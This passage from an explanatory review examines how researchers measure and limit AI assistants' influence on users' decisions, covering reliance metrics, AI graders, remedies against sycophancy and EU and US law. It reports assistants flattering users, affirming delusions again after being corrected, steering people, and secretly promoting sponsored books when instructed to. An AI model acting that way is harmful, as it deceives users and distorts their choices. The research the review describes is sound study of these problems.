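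How much misleading is acceptable is a separate question. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if people using the AI do better than either does alone. In the example, the people alone get 20 answers right, the AI gets 40 and the people with its help get 42. By that definition their reliance is appropriate, although the AI misled eight of them. That might be acceptable for spotting fake hotel reviews, but not for diagnosing cancer. Schemmer and colleagues accept that legal or ethical requirements could call for different thresholds.

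In their own experiment, 200 participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. When the AI gave only its verdict, people switched to right advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. When it also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 39% and 69%. The increase in switching was borderline statistically significant, and the drop in resistance could easily be due to chance. Highlighting therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept good advice, without clearly making them more willing to accept bad advice. But people in both groups were right only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

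*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why the separate figures matter. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points overall. However, people were no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

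### Decisions without a right answer

None of these formulas works for the question of whether to resign, because to put the bookkeeper in either group, a researcher would have to know whether her original answer was wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that the measures come mostly from tasks where people accept or reject a single answer, while generative AI output often has no fixed standard of correctness. Most of the studies they reviewed also covered one-off interactions, whereas the bookkeeper may change her mind several times in one chat.

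The formulas still apply to parts of her decision that have right answers, such as how many months her savings will last and the date of her bonus. If the assistant corrects her on both, that is good evidence that it helped her with the facts, but it could still push her toward a life she does not want.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates an adviser's recommendation from the values behind it. An assistant might tell the bookkeeper to leave because other firms have more prestige, when all she wants is a kinder manager. She was hoping for that recommendation, but the reason is not hers and might lead her to the wrong next job. The paper cites earlier research which found that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Shared values don't guarantee good advice either, because a sycophantic assistant can adopt the user's values as easily as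 her opinions.

The problem is harder if her preferences form during the conversation. Perhaps she had never thought about working part-time until the assistant mentioned it, and by the end it is what she wants most. If we judge the assistant's influence by what she wanted at the start, anything she has learned looks like interference. Using her final preferences instead makes any influence that succeeded look like help.

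Researchers can learn more by varying details that should not matter. In Pilli and Nallur's budget problem, people's choices changed sharply depending on which split was already in place. If a user's preference for part-time work depended that much on whether the assistant mentioned that option second or fourth, it would be a poor basis for changing jobs. There would be more reason to regard the preference as the user's own if it persisted across different orders and wordings and after a week's delay.

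A preference that depends on chance can still be genuine. Someone who happens to hear jazz at 15 may love it for life, and might have loved opera if a friend had owned different records. If a user's choice changes with the order of a list, that is a reason for suspicion, because the order has nothing to do with the merits of the options. An example that shows a user what part-time work is like, by contrast, gives them something to base a preference on. Help is harder to tell from undue influence when the assistant shows several attractive examples of one option and none of another.

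### Satisfaction, endorsement and regret

Asking users does little to resolve these difficulties, because their ratings are a poor guide to how much an assistant has influenced them. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities and found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable. Yet the six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's opinions. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, most participants found even the manipulative assistants helpful.

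Ratings of trust and reliance are not much better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in what they did. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

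A user's later endorsement of a choice may rest on what the assistant led them to believe, even though it seems more convincing for coming after the excitement of the chat. Suppose the assistant convinces the bookkeeper, wrongly, that her manager was about to dismiss her, and she resigns. A year later she is sincerely glad that she left in time, but only because she still believes she was about to be dismissed.

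If an assistant randomly steered half of its users toward one kind of job and half toward another, and both groups later said they were happy with their choice, their happiness would not show which job suited them better. People adapt to what they have, and they know far more about the job they took than about the other one.

A lack of regret is weak evidence for the same reason. Someone who never hears about unpaid leave will not regret missing it. In Banchio and colleagues' model, users never regret an answer, in the model's narrow sense of regret, even when they end up far from the best option. Regret is more informative but still ambiguous, since the bookkeeper might regret a sensible resignation because the job market collapsed a month later.

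Telling people about an influence before asking about their choice comes a little closer to testing whether they would reject that influence if they knew about it. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, a few more readers gave theirs up. But learning that a book is sponsored does not remove the enthusiasm that the assistant's description created, so some readers may have kept their book only because the description still persuaded them.

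The philosopher Sarah Buss questions the test, arguing that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in the small deceptions of courtship. Defenders of the test can reply that manipulation people would agree to is not the wrongful kind. But agreeing to be charmed by a lover does not mean agreeing to be charmed by a company's chatbot, so researchers would have to ask about the particular influence and relationship.

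A better way to ask people whether they endorse their choices would be to first correct any false beliefs, show them the options the assistant left out and let some time pass. Researchers would also ask a comparison group that had not talked to the assistant. If the people who had the chat still endorsed their choices more often than the comparison group, that would be reasonable evidence that the assistant helped, but not proof, because no correction can fully undo a preference that the conversation created.

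### Using AI to grade influence

Researchers often have a language model grade conversations, because users are unreliable judges of their own and there are far too many for people to read. *DeliberationBench* also plans to replace most of its human participants with simulated ones. It would run a new experiment on people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. The plan includes checking the simulations against experimental data. That check matters because a simulation that underestimated a new model's influence would never trigger the experiment that could expose the mistake.

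Graders make mistakes too, as GPT-4o did when it labelled steering in donated ChatGPT histories, and these mistakes distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose undue influence occurs in 100 of 10,000 conversations. A grader finds 90 of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. The measured rate is then 5.9% instead of the true 1%, and about 85% of the flagged conversations are harmless.

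Such errors also distort comparisons. If a second assistant had twice as many real cases, the same grader would report 6.7%, so the second assistant would look only slightly worse. The grader could also rank the assistants in the wrong order if it raised more false alarms for one of them, perhaps because it classified a warm tone as flattery.

Researchers can correct for this if people check a random sample of conversations, including some that the grader did not flag. If $m$ is the rate the grader reports, $s$ the share of real cases it finds and $f$ the share of harmless conversations it flags, then

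$$\text{true rate} = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

With the figures above, this is 0.85% divided by 85%, which gives the correct answer of 1%. But a small error in the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the checkers had estimated that rate at 5.5% instead of 5%, the formula would have given 0.4%. For rare behaviour, a large sample checked by people may be more useful than a million conversations graded by a model.

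The correction also assumes that the people who check the sample can identify undue influence correctly. If two checkers disagree about whether open nagging counts, they will calculate different error rates for the same grader. A model can apply either definition consistently, as in the *HumanAgencyBench* test that penalised assistants for steering users from palindromes toward money, but that consistency is not evidence that the definition is right.

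## Trials of remedies, and the legal limits

Developers can test remedies without first agreeing on a definition of undue influence. Some remedies change the assistant's replies, and others change what users know or do before they follow its advice. Few trials involved people facing real decisions, and in those few, researchers did not check how the decisions turned out.

### Instructions against flattery

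The easiest remedy is to tell the model to agree less. Lee mentions a Georgia Tech simulation, reported in October 2026, in which one such instruction reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. That reduction is relative, so a model that had affirmed 40 of every 100 delusional messages would still affirm about ten. A simulation cannot show whether a person with delusions would accept the franker replies or close the chat.

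Corrections in the middle of a conversation seem to wear off. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had simulated users make delusional claims, then told the model at the fourth turn to be honest. The model disputed the claims, but returned to affirming them within a few turns once the user resumed the original story. It criticised the same claims correctly when given them outside the conversation, so it did not lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but has not tested this. The tests were small, and most used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Their results are consistent with the Georgia Tech result if the instruction in that study stayed in force throughout.

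Rewording the user's message may reduce sycophancy more than instructing the model does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* compared questions with statements of the same claim, on topics such as relationships and health. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in reply to questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher in reply to statements. Statements with "I am convinced" drew more agreement than those with "I believe," which drew more than plain statements.

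The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. The bookkeeper's "I'm convinced my manager wants me gone" would become "Does my manager want me gone?" Rewriting statements this way reduced sycophancy much more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting.

Rewriting the message as a question adds a processing step and may remove something the user wanted the assistant to know. Someone who has already resigned and writes "I believe I did the right thing" may want sympathy rather than a verdict. The rewritten question is also an oracle request in Cheng and colleagues' typology, so the user gets a less flattering answer but still leaves the judgement to the assistant. The tests used single, artificial messages and no human participants, so they don't show whether users would mind.

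Training can change a model's habits more lastingly. After Anthropic's retraining, sycophancy in relationship advice fell by half. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic assistant became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and grew less satisfied with their real social interactions. But most people preferred the sycophantic style when given a choice, so a company that trains it away may lose some of them.

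### Warning labels

A company could instead keep the flattering assistant and warn people about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Everyone talked to a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the chat, in one of three versions:

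- The chatbot is an AI and not a human.
- It is an AI and may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- The same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both warnings about agreement made people trust the assistant less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, with effects of 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

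The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. The warnings could have reduced people's sense of being in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, but the strongest warning probably increased their willingness to make amends by less than half that amount, if at all.

The warnings may have failed because they did not change how understood and cared for people felt. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. "Sponsored" labels failed in a similar way in the bookshop experiment. These warnings cost a company little and give its users little or no protection.

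### Pointing out what the user has left out

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that assistants could interview users instead of validating them. A system from Delft University of Technology does something close to this. For *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) recruited 62 people facing a major life decision. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to an assistant that asked questions but refused to give advice.

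The assistant sorted each person's thoughts into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It scored each category by adding the number of separate thoughts to the number of times the person had expanded on them. For example, if the bookkeeper raised four feelings about her manager and expanded on them six times, feelings would score 10. If she mentioned her savings once and never described an earlier resignation, circumstances would score 1 and experience 0.

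An earlier version of the assistant would have silently moved her to the lowest-scoring category. The new version paused, described the imbalance, asked why it might exist and let her choose where to go next. It did this 232 times across the 62 conversations.

When people continued, 74.4% of their choices moved away from the category that had dominated so far. That is only modestly above the two-thirds expected if they had chosen at random among the three categories on offer. There was also no comparison group, so some people might have broadened their thinking anyway.

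In 28% of cases, people said they had deliberately concentrated on one category because they thought it mattered most. Others attributed the imbalance to an emotion such as guilt, or to a habit of thinking. In one set of 19 cases with the same dominant category and similar scores, people gave eight different kinds of reason. An assistant that treats every imbalance as an oversight would often be wrong. People chose the direction it would have taken in only 45% of cases.

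This is one of the few remedies tested on people facing real and important decisions. However, Tarvirdians and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions improved, and they did not show whether people would use such an assistant unpaid. Someone who wants an answer by Friday, for example, may find it tiresome to explain why she has not mentioned her past.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

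A simpler way to make people think is to withhold the advice until they have made their own decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this cognitive forcing and cites a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In their experiment, 199 people chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients in pictured meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. People followed wrong suggestions less often with designs that forced them to think, including one that required a decision first, than with ordinary explanations. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

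*Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews research on encouraging deliberation and describes the same conflict between usefulness and popularity. It adds that people also rely less on bad advice when checking it is more worthwhile. The meals were hypothetical and the AI did not converse, so the result may not carry over to personal decisions made in a chat.

If users tell a flattering assistant what they have decided, it may argue for that choice. In the UK tests, assistants agreed more when users expressed firmer commitment. The bookkeeper might therefore do better to write down her decision and reasons elsewhere, and ask the assistant about the options without revealing which one she prefers.

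Another approach is for the assistant to give the evidence for and against each option without recommending any. This gives the user less to defer to, but a sycophantic or sponsored assistant could still select evidence that favors one option.

### Showing people their own record

In Cheng and colleagues' study, 52 people who had asked about real problems in their own lives saw an analysis of their chat histories. They rated its usefulness at 6 out of 7 on average, but were more divided on whether it had made them think more carefully about their use of AI. Of the 19 who intended to rely on AI less for judgements and decisions, 16 described changing how they made decisions and three described changing how they wrote to the assistant.

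Those are only intentions, and to get the record, people had to send their private conversations to a Gemini model. An assistant's maker already holds those conversations and could show users such a record without sending the conversations anywhere, though it would have little commercial reason to encourage people to use its product less.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Lawmakers, unlike researchers, have to decide which kinds of influence to forbid. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. The ban took effect in February 2025, and since that August violators have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other obligations under the Act, mainly those for high-risk systems, but not this ban.

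A system breaks the rule only if it meets four conditions together.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive." The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also cover systems that manipulate people without their makers intending it, for instance because they learned to do so from human feedback, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intention, which would exclude much of what assistants do.

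**Material distortion.** The technique must substantially change people's behaviour, or aim to, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

Influence is prohibited only if it appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed choice. The guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

For the ban to apply, the decision must cause someone significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, the ban would not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Many philosophers would still call the method manipulative.

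The table applies these conditions to a shopping assistant that secretly promotes sponsored goods, as in the bookshop experiment, and to one that merely agrees too much. The answers are judgements rather than settled law, because the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

| Condition | Secretly sponsored shopping assistant | Overly agreeable assistant |
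|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably met, if it hides the payment and runs down the alternatives | Doubtful for ordinary agreement, stronger if it invents confirmation |
| Material distortion | Probably met, since persuasion led about 34 more readers in 100 to choose a sponsored book | Hard to prove if the user already had the plan |
| Impaired informed decision | Probably met, because users compare slanted descriptions | Possible, if it leaves out serious risks |
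| Significant harm | Not met for a free book, possible for a loan or a medical product | Possible for a delusion or a ruinous resignation, unlikely for a compliment |

In the shopping case, the main obstacle to applying the ban is showing harm. Under the Act's introductory text, harm can build up over time, but lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. A shop that persuades each customer to pay €5 too much might therefore escape the ban, however many customers it has.

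The main obstacle to a legal case over an agreeable assistant is proving causation. If the bookkeeper was going to resign on Friday anyway, the assistant's praise for the plan did not change the decision. A regulator could cite experiments in which flattery made people less willing to apologise, and the company could respond with Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with no chat at all. It would be easier to make a case about a user who acted on a delusion that the assistant had repeatedly confirmed.

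Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique. It could protect a child or someone in extreme poverty from an assistant that exploits their situation. It does not clearly cover loneliness alone.

### Advertising law and companion chatbots

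Consumer law fits the shopping assistant better because it does not require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits paid advertisements and paid rankings in search results unless they are clearly disclosed. Related EU rules define a search broadly enough to include a phrase or "other input," so a request typed into a chat could qualify. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices. Its staff wrote in 2023 that people should know if a chatbot is steering them toward a product because of a commercial relationship.

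These rules mostly require disclosure, and the bookshop experiment showed that a company can provide it without weakening its sales pitch. Other parts of consumer law forbid misleading descriptions, but a true remark that a rival novel starts slowly would be hard to challenge.

Utah goes further for mental health chatbots. A 2025 law requires them to identify advertisements and disclose sponsorship, and forbids using what a person writes in the chat to target or adapt advertising. The law does not cover general shopping assistants.

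Laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with self-harm and with users who might mistake the chatbot for a person. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It also requires companies to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break, and it allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

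California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it might include a general assistant, but it excludes bots used only for customer service. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. Neither state's law prohibits an assistant from agreeing too much with an adult.

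These disclosures closely resemble the plain notice that made no difference in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. They are meant to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, so that result is no argument against them, but lawmakers who want to limit sycophancy will need a different tool. Another New York bill, S9051B, comes closer to regulating the assistant's behaviour because it targets features of AI companions that are considered unsafe for minors.

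### The companies' own rules

The companies' published rules for their models cover much more than the law does. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says that a model should not be sycophantic or steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. An October 2025 revision added that models should support people's ties with others and not encourage isolation. When OpenAI announced its advertising tests in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and said that it does not optimise for time spent in the product.

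Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published the same month, also rejects flattery and judges reliance by whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who wants to improve their own skills should get a different kind of help. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to people's lives. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the document treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. This resembles the test of whether the person would reject the influence on learning of it, and has the same weakness.

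Google DeepMind treats AI influence on users mainly as a severe risk. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The addition covers models that could change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings, so it hardly applies to everyday flattery, such as an assistant praising a weak business plan.

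Written rules do not guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI's rules had long forbidden sycophancy, but GPT-6 Astra still failed many of the *FIGS* tests for it. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses restrict and adapt Claude, but not turn it against its users' basic interests. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models that secretly promoted sponsored books when instructed to. Promoting a free novel may not affect anyone's basic interests, but the same instructions could be used to promote a loan.
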